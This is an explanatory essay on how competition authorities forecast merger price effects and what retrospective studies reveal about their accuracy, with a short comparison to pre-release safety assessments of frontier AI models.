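# What merger retrospectives reveal about predicting harm before AI deployment

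## How merger reviews and AI release assessments forecast harm

A merger puts two companies under one owner. If the two used to compete, the merger can hurt customers, because the owner can raise prices at one firm without losing the buyers who switch to the other. Mergers can also cut costs, which may lead to lower prices. Competition authorities in most large economies therefore review big mergers before the companies combine and try to predict which effect will be larger. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice conduct these reviews.

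Economists also measure what happened to prices and, less often, to quality or costs after completed mergers, in studies called merger retrospectives. FTC economists have produced them since a 1984 study of two mergers in the microfilm industry, partly to learn whether the agency lets too many harmful deals through and partly to test its forecasting tools. AI companies now make similar forecasts when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. The record of how those forecasts turned out is still short, which is one reason to look at a field with four decades of practice.

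### Why merger control is a forecasting task

Before 1976, companies in the United States could, and often did, close a merger before the government had reviewed it properly. The authorities sued afterwards, and customers bore the harm while the lawsuits dragged on. According to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, even an agency that proved a merger unlawful often could not get a court to unwind it. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait before closing them. In *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers*, Farrell and Shapiro (2008), both former heads of economics at the Antitrust Division, compare separating merged firms to unscrambling eggs and give this as the reason merger review is almost always forward-looking.

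The buyer and seller both file forms describing the deal and their businesses (in 2025 the basic size threshold for filing rose to $126.4 million), and then they normally must wait 30 days before closing. One of the two agencies takes the case. If its staff want to know more, they issue a "second request", a detailed demand for documents and data, and the agency has another 30 days to act once the companies have substantially complied. The companies have no deadline for complying, so real investigations run far longer than the two statutory periods combined. Significant US investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.9 months on average, more than two months below the 2025 average, according to the law firm Dechert's tracker, *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

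Very few deals get that far. In the fiscal year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions to the agencies, which could legally issue a second request for 1,944 of them. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of those 1,944 and issued second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1%. Second requests were more common among very large deals, with 4 issued for the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion. Over the same year, the agencies took action against 18 mergers. They sued over five and settled five by consent order, a binding agreement that often obliges the companies to sell part of the business. The companies abandoned another four deals and restructured the last four after the Department of Justice raised concerns. In effect, an agency can clear a deal, clear it with changes (a remedy), or try to stop it in court.

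An agency reviewing a merger has to guess how a market that does not exist yet will work. According to Daniel Hosken, an FTC economist, in Oxera's *Ex post merger review* (2011), the staff have a few months to learn what the firms make and who buys it, identify the substitutes, judge how readily customers and producers could switch, estimate the savings, and predict whether new competitors would enter. The industry also changes from case to case. *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2009) reports about 71 second requests a year over the previous decade, in roughly 80 different industries. It adds that staff often have little evidence beyond company documents and the testimony of executives and other people in the market.

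The legal standard allows for some uncertainty. The Clayton Act bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and Farrell and Shapiro suggest reading the "may" as an admission that the government cannot strictly prove a future effect. Public enforcers can also disagree about the same deal. In 2026 the Department of Justice closed an eight-month investigation of the merger between Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery after concluding that the combined company would compete better against larger streaming platforms. A coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block the merger, as Dechert reports.

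### Concentration thresholds, pricing pressure and simulation

The oldest of the three main forecasting tools uses only market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 under a monopoly; five equal firms give 2,000 and six give 1,667. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². Under *Guideline 1* of their December 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 to the HHI and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the combined firm over 30% of the market. This structural presumption goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court decision, *Philadelphia National Bank*, and companies can rebut it with evidence about their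 particular deal.

In a market of five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest firms merge, the HHI rises by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 to 2,550. That is enough for the agencies to presume harm under both the 2023 guidelines and the 2010 guidelines, which set thresholds of 2,500 for the HHI and 200 for the increase (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If the shares were instead 30, 25, 20, 15, 5 and 5 percent, a merger between the firm with 15 percent and one with 5 percent would raise the HHI by 150 to 2,350, which is enough for the agencies to presume harm today but would not have been in 2015.

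The 2023 guidelines remain in force in late 2026. A change of administration had raised doubts about them, but the FTC's new chairman soon told his staff that they would stay in effect until the agencies adopted a revision (Ferguson, 2025, *Merger Guidelines*). Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a practitioners' guide, still treats them as shaping the agencies' reviews. The lower thresholds, 1,800 and 100, are the ones the agencies used from 1982 until 2010. The agencies say that these thresholds better reflect both the law and the risk of harm. Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025), in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, point out that the agencies supported the claim about the law with plenty of case law but gave no economic evidence for the claim about harm.

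A firm's market share depends on how the market is defined. In 2007 Whole Foods set out to buy Wild Oats, a rival chain of natural and organic grocers. The FTC argued for a market of premium natural and organic supermarkets, in which the deal joined the two largest firms. The companies could answer that their customers also shopped at ordinary supermarkets, and that their combined share of a market including those stores would be small. A district court held that the FTC had not proved its market, but the FTC later won an appeal that sent the case back. Farrell and Shapiro object that neither definition sensibly describes two chains that are unusually close rivals but also have other rivals.

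Their alternative, upward pricing pressure, does without the boundary. Suppose brands A and B each sell for $10 and cost $6 to make, and that a quarter of the customers who leave A when its price rises go to B. Before a merger, A's owner counts all of those customers as lost. Afterwards the owner earns $4 on each one who turns up at B, so every sale that A loses brings back 0.25 × $4 = $1 on average. Raising A's price becomes more attractive, by as much as if A's unit cost had gone up by a dollar. Cost savings push the other way. If the merger trims A's unit cost by 5%, or 30 cents, the net pressure is 70 cents upward. In symbols:

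UPP for A = D × (P_B − C_B) − E × C_A

Here D is the fraction of A's lost sales that B picks up, P_B is B's price, C_A and C_B are the costs of making one more unit of each brand, and E is the proportional saving. The 70 cents is not a predicted price rise. Farrell and Shapiro deliberately leave out how B and the remaining rivals would adjust their prices in turn, which keeps the calculation short. They treat a positive result only as a presumption that the companies may rebut.

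Merger simulation forecasts prices after firms have adjusted to the merger. An analyst first uses pre-merger sales data, such as supermarket scanner records, to estimate how many buyers each product loses when its price rises and which products they switch to, if any. The analyst then assumes how firms compete, commonly that each sets its most profitable prices, taking its rivals' prices as given (economists call this Bertrand competition). If that assumption holds, the analyst can infer each product's cost by finding the cost at which its observed price would have been the most profitable. Finally, the analyst treats the merging firms' products as having one owner, subtracts any expected cost savings, and solves for the prices at which no firm could earn more by changing its own. The forecast is the difference between these prices and the old ones.

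Ashenfelter and colleagues like the method because an outsider can inspect every assumption, which is harder to do with someone's reading of company documents and testimony. But the forecast depends on those assumptions. Wohlleben and Bernardini got different price effects from each of several combinations of assumptions about demand and competition. Hosken wrote in 2011 that the first comparisons of forecasts with real mergers gave mixed results.

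### Measuring the outcome and scoring the forecast

Comparing prices before and after a merger is not enough to check any of these forecasts. Ashenfelter and colleagues imagine two large Midwestern petrol refiners that merged on 1 January 2008. Petrol in the region cost about $3.03 a gallon just before that date, $4.03 six months later and $1.57 at the end of the year. These changes would not show that the merged firm first used market power to raise prices and then became much more efficient, because crude oil rose from about $96 a barrel to $140 and then fell to $39 over the same period.

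The researcher needs to know what the price would have been without the merger, which no one can observe. Researchers usually estimate it with a method called difference-in-differences. Say the merged firm's brand costs 10% more a year after the deal, while a product with similar ingredients and buyers, made by a company outside the merger, costs 6% more. The researcher assumes the brand's price would have risen 6% anyway and attributes the remaining increase, about 4 percentage points, to the merger. The estimate depends on the choice of comparison product. Products that share costs and customers with the merged brand tend to compete with it, so the merger may have raised their prices too, and 4 points would then be too low. A product from a distant market avoids that problem, but its costs may have changed for unrelated reasons.

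A forecast can differ from the outcome in two ways. A false alarm (type I error) stops something that would have done no harm, and a miss (type II error) allows something that does harm. Researchers can find misses much more easily because a harmful merger that went ahead leaves years of prices to study, while a blocked merger leaves no post-merger prices.

Stricter thresholds usually reduce misses but increase false alarms. Wohlleben and Bernardini measured this tradeoff in simulated mergers. They generated 30,000 markets of four to nine firms, merged two firms at random in each, and treated the simulated price change as the truth. They counted a flagged merger as a false alarm if it lowered prices, and an unflagged merger as a miss if it raised them by at least 2%.

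| Rule | Price-lowering mergers flagged | Harmful mergers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 thresholds | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| 2023 thresholds | 53.1% | 0.03% |
| HHI increase above 200, at any level | 32.8% | 0% |

The simplest rule did better than the 2023 thresholds on both counts. Flagging a merger is a milder step than blocking it, since the agency can investigate further and still let the deal proceed, but it may not get a second chance to stop a merger it has already allowed. The exact figures are also open to doubt because customers in the simulated markets who abandon a product switch to its rivals in proportion to market share. This makes shares an unusually good guide to who competes with whom, which probably makes every rule in the table look more accurate than it would be in real markets.

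Two further measures matter for numerical forecasts. Calibration is how closely the predicted sizes or rates match the ones researchers later observe. Ranking accuracy is how well a forecast separates more harmful cases from less harmful ones, even if the predicted levels are wrong. A forecaster who predicts price rises of 1%, 3% and 5% for three mergers that actually produce rises of 5%, 7% and 9% has ranked them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives every merger a 10% chance of doing harm is well calibrated if a tenth of them do harm, but the forecast can't help identify which ones. An agency picking 40 deals out of 2,000 for closer review mainly needs accurate ranking. To decide whether a particular deal's savings outweigh the loss of competition, it also needs calibration.

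### How developers assess an AI model before release

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, are also assessed before public release, mostly by the companies that build them. Some of these pre-deployment evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Others test behavior, such as whether the model deceives its users or goes along with harmful requests. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that lists the safeguards it promises to have in place before release for each level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, also examine some models, though their access depends largely on the developer. The company then releases the model,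 releases it with restrictions, or holds it back.

Merger reviews and AI release assessments are comparable because both require a decision before any harm can show, based largely on evidence from the firm that wants to go ahead. But a merger agency is a public body that can go to court, while an AI developer usually decides whether to release its own product. Merger staff also mostly forecast prices, which can be measured later, while AI assessors have to consider many kinds of harm, some of them rare and some with no agreed unit of measurement. AI assessors do have the advantage that a developer can test its model before release on as many cases as its budget allows, whereas nobody can try out a merger in advance.

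## What happened to prices after individual mergers

Merger filings in the United States more than doubled between 1994 and 1999, and the antitrust agencies blocked or modified only a small share of the deals. Orley Ashenfelter of Princeton University and Daniel Hosken of the FTC wanted to know whether the agencies had been too lenient. For *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices* (2010), they picked allowed mergers that looked likely to do harm, because most deals raise no competition problem and they would have learned little from a random sample.

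They searched a directory of deals for completed mergers between makers of competing consumer products. They chose five in markets that press reports described as somewhat concentrated. Procter & Gamble bought Tambrands, a maker of feminine hygiene products. Aurora Foods bought the Log Cabin syrup business from Kraft, Pennzoil bought the rival motor oil Quaker State, and General Mills bought Ralcorp's branded cereals. Guinness and Grand Metropolitan combined their spirits businesses.

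Ashenfelter and Hosken used price data from scanners in supermarkets and other retail stores. They compared the branded products mainly with store brands, which have much the same ingredients but which most buyers of the branded products regard as distant substitutes. They compared equal periods before and after each merger and dropped the data within three months of the merger date, because outsiders can't tell exactly when two firms begin to set prices together. In an earlier summary under the same title, Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008) report that some prices rose after four of the five mergers, typically by 3% to 7%. Using other comparison products and time windows changed the size of some estimates, but prices still did not fall and most likely rose.

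Ashenfelter and Hosken treat these figures as an upper bound on the price rises from other mergers that the agencies allowed, and as a lower bound on the rises that blocked mergers would have caused. Both bounds depend on how well Ashenfelter and Hosken chose the five mergers. They used the public record, while the agencies had seen company documents and heard testimony, so a merger that attracted no press attention could have raised prices more than any of the five. The estimates may also be too low if supermarkets charged more for their own syrup once Log Cabin became more expensive.

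If an agency blocked only mergers whose market power would outweigh their cost savings, prices after the borderline mergers it allowed should rise about as often as they fall. Prices after these five mostly rose, which suggests that enforcement was too lenient, at least for consumer products. But the study could only find harmful mergers that had been allowed. Ashenfelter and Hosken point out that a stricter agency might also have stopped efficient mergers, and they had no way to count those.

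### Fourteen grocery mergers

Five risky-looking mergers can't show whether the signs of risk are reliable, because there are no safe-looking mergers to compare them with. *Do retail mergers affect competition?* (Hosken, Olson and Smith, 2018) included both. It studied 14 US regions where supermarkets merged at roughly the same time, eight of them highly concentrated and six less so. It used prices for 26 grocery items from a cost-of-living survey, in which staff at about 350 local chambers of commerce record what particular shops charge for particular items, such as a pound of T-bone steak or a two-litre bottle of Coca-Cola.

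Companies may choose to merge in places where they already expect prices to change, and a simple comparison with other cities would mistake that change for an effect of the merger. Hosken and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to comparison cities that had looked about as likely to have a merger, or by leaving out the others. They also used the synthetic control method, which combines several unaffected cities into one artificial city whose prices tracked the merger city's prices before the merger. The approaches gave similar results.

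| Market | Prices rose more than 2% | Little change | Prices fell more than 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concentrated (8 mergers) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Less concentrated (6 mergers) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose an agency had blocked every merger in the first row and allowed every merger in the second. If a price rise above 2% counts as harm, it would have prevented four of the five harmful mergers. That is decent ranking for such a crude rule, but half of the eight blocked mergers would have done no harm, including one that cut prices by more than 2%.

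Fourteen mergers is also a small sample. If concentration made no difference and the five price rises fell at random among the 14, at least four would land in the concentrated group about 24% of the time. The price falls are harder to attribute to chance, since at most one of the five would land in that group only about 6% of the time. So the study's evidence that mergers in less concentrated markets often lower grocery prices is at least as strong as its evidence for the more familiar idea that mergers in concentrated markets raise them.

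### Averages from the United States and Europe

Economists have tried to get around small samples by pooling many studies. The best-known attempt is a 2015 book by the economist John Kwoka, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Kwoka collected published estimates for 42 US mergers and seven other deals between competitors, such as joint ventures, reduced each to a single number and averaged them. When a study gave several estimates, he used the one its authors preferred, or the mean if they had no preference. The average estimate for the mergers was a price rise of about 7.2%. He concluded that the US agencies allow too many harmful mergers, that their remedies do little to contain market power, and that enforcement has become more lax over time.

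Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell (2016), in *What can merger retrospectives tell us?*, applied Kwoka's procedure to Europe. They found 22 studies of 27 mergers, in industries from hospitals and brewing to lorry trailers. After excluding two mergers that the authorities had blocked, they found an average estimated price increase of 3.0%, and about three-quarters of the estimates were below 5%. Mergers approved with remedies did not, on average, lead to higher prices.

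The European average depends almost entirely on one deal. Mariuzzo and colleagues included two estimates of the price rise after GlaxoSmithKline bought a painkiller business from AstraZeneca in Sweden, 42% by one method and 34% by another. Without those two estimates, the average drops from 3.0% to 0.2%. They rightly point out that merger control exists to prevent price rises of that size, so calling this one an outlier is a little odd. Still, hardly any of the mergers raised prices by about 3%, and in 12 of the 27 estimates prices did not rise.

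Another problem with the 3.0% average is that seven of the 27 estimates use modelled prices rather than observed ones. They come from simulations run after the merger on pre-merger information. The other 20, which use difference-in-differences, average 1.7%, or slightly below zero without the painkiller deal. The result for remedies is also less reliable than it looks, because researchers used simulation more often for mergers in which an authority had intervened.

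Price effects also vary between mergers in a larger pool. *Price Effects of Horizontal Mergers* (Stöhr, 2024) combined 52 studies of 82 mergers and similar deals from seven European and North American jurisdictions. It found that industry alone was a poor guide to whether prices would rise or fall. Prices tended to rise more after larger or more important deals, and after deals in markets that were already highly concentrated. The link with concentration also appears in the grocery study and in Europe, but the pools overlap, so these are not independent confirmations. Stöhr accepted each study's result regardless of its method, so any mistakes in the original studies carry over into her pool.

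### The dispute over Kwoka's figures

In *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018), the FTC economists Vita and Osinski questioned both the sample and the statistics in Kwoka's book. Kwoka (2017) defended his choices in a reply with the same title as the book, and Vita (2018) answered him in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Each side had a stake in the other's work. Vita was a deputy director of the FTC bureau whose work the book called into question, and economists from that bureau had written or co-written 14 of the 27 studies of individual mergers the book relied on.

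Part of the dispute is about which mergers belong in the sample. Vita objected to including mergers from the 1970s and airline and railway mergers that other government bodies had decided. Whether he is right depends on how the average is used. A decades-old railway merger is good evidence of how mergers affect prices, but poor evidence for Kwoka's further conclusion that the FTC and the Department of Justice are too lenient today.

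They also disagreed about which studies to include. Kwoka included a 2007 article on petrol mergers whose estimates were identical to those in a 2004 report by Congress's audit office. FTC staff had redone that report's analysis with other statistical methods and got different results, but Kwoka left their paper out because it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or a recognised working-paper series. Vita replied that Kwoka had used another FTC staff report, from 1992, that failed the same test. Vita has the better case on this point, because a selection rule protects against bias only if the researcher applies it every time. A reader of the book would also not have learned that anyone had challenged the petrol estimates.

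Kwoka gave each merger equal weight when he averaged the price changes. Vita wanted him to give more weight to precise estimates, which have small standard errors. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance. Suppose one study finds a price rise of 10% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a study of another merger finds a rise of 1% with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 5.5%. The usual method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, so the first gets a weight of 1/25, the second gets a weight of 1, and the average falls to 1.3%.

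Vita showed that the textbook Kwoka had cited in his defence recommends this weighting. But the simplest form of the method suits repeated measurements of one quantity, such as several trials of the same drug, and different mergers have different effects. Statisticians allow for this by adding the variance between cases to each squared standard error. If true merger effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, the weights in the example become 1/125 and 1/101, and the average rises back to 5.0%. That assumption is plausible, since the European estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, although some of that was noise. Equal weighting may therefore have distorted Kwoka's average less than Vita implied.

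Vita's complaint that Kwoka reported no standard errors for his averages is harder to answer. Kwoka put the average price rise at about 7% for six mergers that the agencies had approved on condition that the firms sell assets, and at 16% for four approved with promises about conduct. He later conceded that three of the ten, including two purchases by the microfilm maker Xidex, did not belong, because the underlying studies had not examined the remedy. Dropping one of the three cut the first average from 7.0% to 5.6%. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether the gap between the two kinds of remedy is real.

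The claim that enforcement had weakened is no stronger. Kwoka compared how often the agencies cleared mergers in the 1980s and the 2000s, but left out those they cleared without a public explanation. When Vita included those, he found that the agencies had cleared 5 of 10 mergers in the 1980s and 4 of 7 in the 2000s.

Kwoka's broadest finding, that prices rose on average after the mergers economists have studied, holds up better. Mariuzzo and Ormosi (2019), in *Post-merger Price Dynamics Matters, So Why Do Merger Retrospectives Ignore It?*, took the studies in Kwoka's collection and in the European review and kept those whose standard errors they could find or calculate. For 52 mergers with a single estimate covering up to two years, the unweighted average was a rise of 3.2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Three other ways of weighting gave averages between 4.6% and 5.1%. Chance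 alone is very unlikely to produce an average that far from zero, but all four are well below Kwoka's 7.2%. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove his figure wrong, but it does suggest that an average from this literature could vary by a couple of percentage points either way, depending on choices about which reasonable economists disagree.

### Which mergers economists study

However they are weighted, these averages don't show the effect of a typical merger, because economists like to study controversial deals and need price data. In 2009 Ashenfelter and colleagues noted that most existing studies covered airlines, banking, hospitals and petroleum, where price data are public. The same industries recur throughout the FTC's current bibliography of merger retrospectives. Hosken and colleagues knew of only about 60 published studies of merger prices, a tiny fraction of the deals companies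 have reported to the US agencies.

Economists tend to study controversial mergers, which probably pushes the averages up, because mergers that worried nobody are less likely to raise prices. They also need data, which limits the mergers they can study and could push the averages either way. Blocked mergers are missing too. If the agencies block the mergers that would have raised prices most, the average for allowed mergers understates the effect all the proposed mergers would have had. These distortions don't cancel out in any predictable way. Mariuzzo and colleagues therefore warn against generalising beyond their sample, or even comparing their average with Kwoka's.

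Some conclusions hold despite this problem. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox*, a 1978 book that helped make American merger policy more permissive, that mergers rarely hurt consumers unless they create a monopoly or a dominant firm. His proposed rule would generally have allowed mergers that left three significant companies in a market. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2014) reviewed the retrospectives in *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?* and concluded that mergers can raise prices even when several firms remain. A few well-measured cases are enough to show that this can happen, however the researchers chose them, but estimating how often it happens requires something close to a complete list of mergers. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) set out to assemble such a list for US consumer goods in *Merger Effects and Antitrust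 Enforcement*.

### Price rises that fade and price rises that come late

Even for a single merger, the estimated price effect can depend on how long the researcher tracks prices. If prices rise 10% in the first year after a merger and return to their old level in the second, a study that measures each year separately will report 10% and then zero. A study that averages the two years will report a 5% rise, which looks like lasting harm. Mariuzzo and Ormosi found that more than 80% of the 68 mergers in their full sample had only estimates that combined the years in this way.

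Averaging the years also makes the result look more certain. If each yearly estimate in the example has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the 5% average has a standard error of about 2.1. The average increase is then statistically significant by the usual test, even though prices had returned to their pre-merger level by the second year.

The difference matters because agencies may accept a merger if they expect new competitors to arrive soon enough to bring prices back down. The European Commission's guidelines normally allow two years for this, and the American guidelines of 2010 used a similar period. For most of the mergers in the sample, the estimates covered less than two years, which is too short to check this expectation.

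For ten mergers, Mariuzzo and Ormosi did have separate figures for each year. Prices were on average 5.4% higher in the first year than before the merger, and 1.0% lower in the second. The standard error for the second year is 2 points, so the average could plausibly lie between a fall of 5% and a rise of 3%. Ten mergers from five papers are too few to show that post-merger price rises usually fade, and even if they do, customers have still overpaid for a year.

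Sometimes prices rise only later. Hosken and colleagues describe a study of two grocery chains in Madison, Wisconsin, where prices did not rise in the months just after the merger but were higher than in a comparison market two years later. Anyone who looked only at those first months would have concluded that the merger was harmless. But the comparison becomes less trustworthy with each extra year, because more events unrelated to the merger, such as a new factory or a failed harvest, can affect prices. Reporting each year separately, as Mariuzzo and Ormosi recommend, at least lets readers see whether an effect is growing or fading.

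### Working back from the price to the forecast

Suppose a researcher shows that prices rose 5% after a merger that an agency had allowed. The agency may have wrongly predicted no change, or it may have judged a rise unlikely but possible and been unlucky. It may also have expected the 5% but doubted that it could win in court, or expected the rise to disappear once a new competitor arrived. Prices would be the same in all four cases, and agencies often clear mergers without publishing their reasons. A retrospective can therefore measure the harm from a merger that was wrongly allowed without showing whether anyone forecast badly. Calibration is even harder to assess, because that requires a predicted number to compare with the observed one.

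Researchers can better judge whether a decision was mistaken when the authority has published its reasoning. Mariuzzo and colleagues compared the price estimates with the European decisions and found that about half of the decisions looked as if they might be mistaken. After examining these more closely, they judged that only a few were likely to be errors. In the others, the authority might have given priority to something other than price, the evidence might have been faulty, or the result might have been due to chance. This difference is a reason not to score forecasters on outcomes alone, although the closer examination relies heavily on the researchers' own judgement.

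Another approach is to reconstruct the forecast. Mariuzzo and colleagues describe work from 2014 by Malcolm Coate, who estimated how likely the FTC was to challenge each of 19 mergers that other economists had studied. Prices tended to rise after mergers with a high estimated chance of a challenge, and rose less often after those with a low one. This is some evidence of ranking accuracy, because the features that worried the agency were associated with higher prices. But the probabilities came from Coate's model of the agency's behaviour, not from predictions its staff had recorded, and they measure the chance of a lawsuit rather than the size of a price rise.

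Hospital mergers come closest to a proper test, because the hospitals that defeated the FTC had to state their assumptions in court. After a run of these defeats, the FTC began a project in 2002 to study completed mergers. Courts had relied on a particular method of defining markets and on the belief that non-profit hospitals would not use market power to charge more. Later studies showed that the method made markets much too large, and the price studies contradicted the belief about non-profits. The FTC has since won several hospital cases, and according to Vita and Osinski, an appeals court cited the agency's retrospectives in one of them, against Advocate Health Care in 2016.

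## Studies of whole populations of mergers and the size of the forecasting error

Handpicked samples can't show how often mergers do harm, and agencies rarely publish the price changes they expect. In a study published in the *American Economic Review* in August 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues addressed both problems for US packaged consumer goods, such as food, drink and cosmetics. They listed the large deals between makers of these goods from 2006 to 2017 and measured how prices changed. They then compared the mergers that the agencies challenged with the ones they allowed to estimate how accurate the agencies' forecasts were.

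### Prices after 47 deals

Deals between large companies often affect more than one market. If two food companies both sell canned soup and instant coffee, Bhattacharya and colleagues count one merger in soup and another in coffee. Counted this way, their sample has 129 mergers from 47 deals. They explain their method in detail in a December 2023 draft, which uses almost the same sample (130 mergers from 50 deals). To be included in the draft's sample, a deal had to be worth at least $280 million, and the two firms had to sell competing products in the same metropolitan area. News coverage did not affect whether a deal was included.

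For each product, the researchers used supermarket scanner data from the two years before the merger to estimate the brand's price trend and seasonal swings. They projected these over the next two years and attributed any gap between the projected and actual prices to the merger. If a brand's price had been rising 2% a year and was 7% higher a year after the merger, they would attribute about 5 percentage points to the merger. A sudden jump in the price of wheat could produce the same gap, so the researchers also tried controlling for ingredient prices and local incomes. The average effect in the draft rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

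They also tried a version of difference-in-differences, with a comparison group of cities where the merging firms together had less than 2% of sales. The average then fell to -0.4%. This version probably understates the price rises, because many firms set one price for a whole region, so a merger could raise prices in the comparison cities too. It also excludes 40 of the 130 mergers, mostly because the firms sold their products everywhere or hardly anywhere.

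In the published study, the average price change ranges from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 1.0%, depending on the method. In the pooled case studies, the average rises were 3% or more, probably in part because economists had chosen controversial mergers, though the industries they chose were also different from those in the published study.

Comparing merging firms' prices with those of competing products can mislead. In the draft, the merging firms' prices did not change on average, while their rivals' prices rose by 2.1%. A researcher who had used the rivals' products as the comparison would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the average merger cut prices by about 2%.

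### Why the small average is misleading

Bhattacharya and colleagues found an average near zero because large price rises and large falls cancelled out. The average would also be near zero if mergers hardly affected prices, but then reviewing them would be a waste of time. The standard deviation of the price effects was between 4.0 and 7.5 percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a standard deviation of 4 points means that about 23% of mergers raise prices by more than 3% and another 23% lower them by more than 3%. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, each group grows to about 34%.

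Some of this variation is measurement error, but probably not much. When the researchers corrected for it in the draft, the standard deviation fell only from 6.3 to 5.5 points. Many of the large price rises also lasted. In the quarter of mergers with the biggest rises, the merging firms' prices were about 10% higher after five months and rose again about a year after the merger. The researchers picked this group for its high prices over the whole two years, which partly explains this persistence, but the result still shows that customers can't count on new competitors to undo every increase.

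An agency has to distinguish mergers that raise prices by 5% from mergers that lower them by 5%, and the average price effect doesn't show how hard that is.

The average also can't show whether enforcement is strict, a point the researchers credit to the economist Dennis Carlton. If an agency foresaw every price change perfectly and blocked any merger that would raise prices by more than 6%, the mergers it allowed would range from large price cuts to rises of up to 6%. Their average could easily be zero. The worst merger it allowed would be a better measure of how much harm it tolerates. But real agencies make mistakes, so the worst merger may be one the agency thought was harmless. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore had to estimate the agencies' tolerance and forecasting error together.

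### From a noisy investigation to a decision

In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, an agency starts with a prior, which is the price change it expects, based on concentration, before it investigates. In their 2023 draft, they estimate that every 100 points a merger adds to the HHI raise the expected price change by about 0.66 percentage points. Actual price changes vary around the prior with a standard deviation of 5.97 percentage points. A merger that adds 300 points to the HHI, well above the current threshold of 100, therefore has an expected price change only about 2 percentage points higher than a merger that adds nothing. Concentration helps predict price changes, but an agency that relied on it alone would often be badly wrong.

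Prices rose somewhat less after mergers in highly concentrated markets (those with a high HHI) than after other mergers, possibly because firms in such markets only propose a merger if they can point to large cost savings. But within a single merger, the merging firms' prices rose more in cities with a high HHI. This comparison is less affected by differences between the kinds of deals that firms propose.

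The agency then investigates and estimates the price change. Economists call this estimate a noisy signal because it is right on average but subject to random error. In the draft, this error has a standard deviation of 4.26 points. The agency combines its prior with the signal and challenges the merger, by going to court or demanding a remedy, if the price rise it now expects is above a threshold.

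Nobody outside the agencies can see these signals, so the researchers estimated them using the fact that agencies scrutinise mergers more closely when the firms have larger sales. Larger sales mean that more customers would pay a higher price, but the researchers assume that sales don't affect the percentage by which prices change. Suppose some small mergers raise prices by 10%, but no large ones raise them by more than 6%. This would suggest that the agencies block large mergers that would raise prices by more than 6%, and can forecast accurately enough to identify them. If the number of large mergers instead falls gradually as the price rise gets bigger, the forecasts are probably noisier.

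According to the published study, the agencies appear to challenge mergers that they expect to raise prices by more than a certain threshold, which averages 4.8% to 6.3%. The draft put the average at 8% to 9%.

### A forecast of 7% that leads to approval

The draft's numbers are enough to work through an example. Suppose an agency initially expects a merger to raise prices by 1%, and its investigation suggests 10%. It shouldn't simply replace 1% with 10%, because a high signal is partly the result of chance. The right weight on the signal depends on how much mergers vary compared with how noisy investigations are:

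Weight on the signal = 5.97² ÷ (5.97² + 4.26²) = 35.6 ÷ 53.8 ≈ 0.66

Expected rise = 1% + 0.66 × (10% − 1%) ≈ 7%

The remaining error has a standard deviation of √(35.6 × 18.1 ÷ 53.8), or about 3.5 points. It was 5.97 points before the investigation, so the investigation reduces it by about 40%. Among mergers with the same prior, the correlation between the final forecast and the actual price change would be about 0.8. The forecasts would rank these mergers well, but individual forecasts would be imprecise. If the agency expects a rise of 7%, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between zero and 14%.

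The draft's average threshold is 8.3%, so the agency in the example allows the merger, even though there is about a 98% chance that prices will rise. If they rise by 7%, exactly as forecast, a merger retrospective will correctly classify the merger as a miss. But the agency allowed the merger because its threshold was high, and a better forecast would have led to the same decision.

Under the lower threshold in the published study, a forecast price rise of 7% would lead to a challenge, but a merger with an expected rise of 4% would go through. If the forecasting error is still 3.5 points, that merger would have about an 87% chance of raising prices.

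### Stricter thresholds and better forecasts

Bhattacharya and colleagues used the draft's estimates to calculate what would happen if the agencies kept their forecasting ability but lowered the threshold for challenging mergers. They counted an unchallenged merger as a miss if it raised prices at all, and a challenged merger as a false alarm if it would have lowered prices.

| Average threshold | Mergers challenged | Share of allowed mergers that raise prices | False alarms |
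|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (draft's estimate) | Current number | About three-fifths | Very rare |
| 5% | Almost three times as many | About half | Still rare |
| 0% | Almost two-thirds of all mergers | About a quarter | 15% of challenges |

With a 5% threshold, the average price change after allowed mergers would fall by about 1 percentage point, to 0.2%. The published study reaches the same broad conclusion, that stricter enforcement would stop more harmful mergers and very few good ones but would give the agencies far more work.

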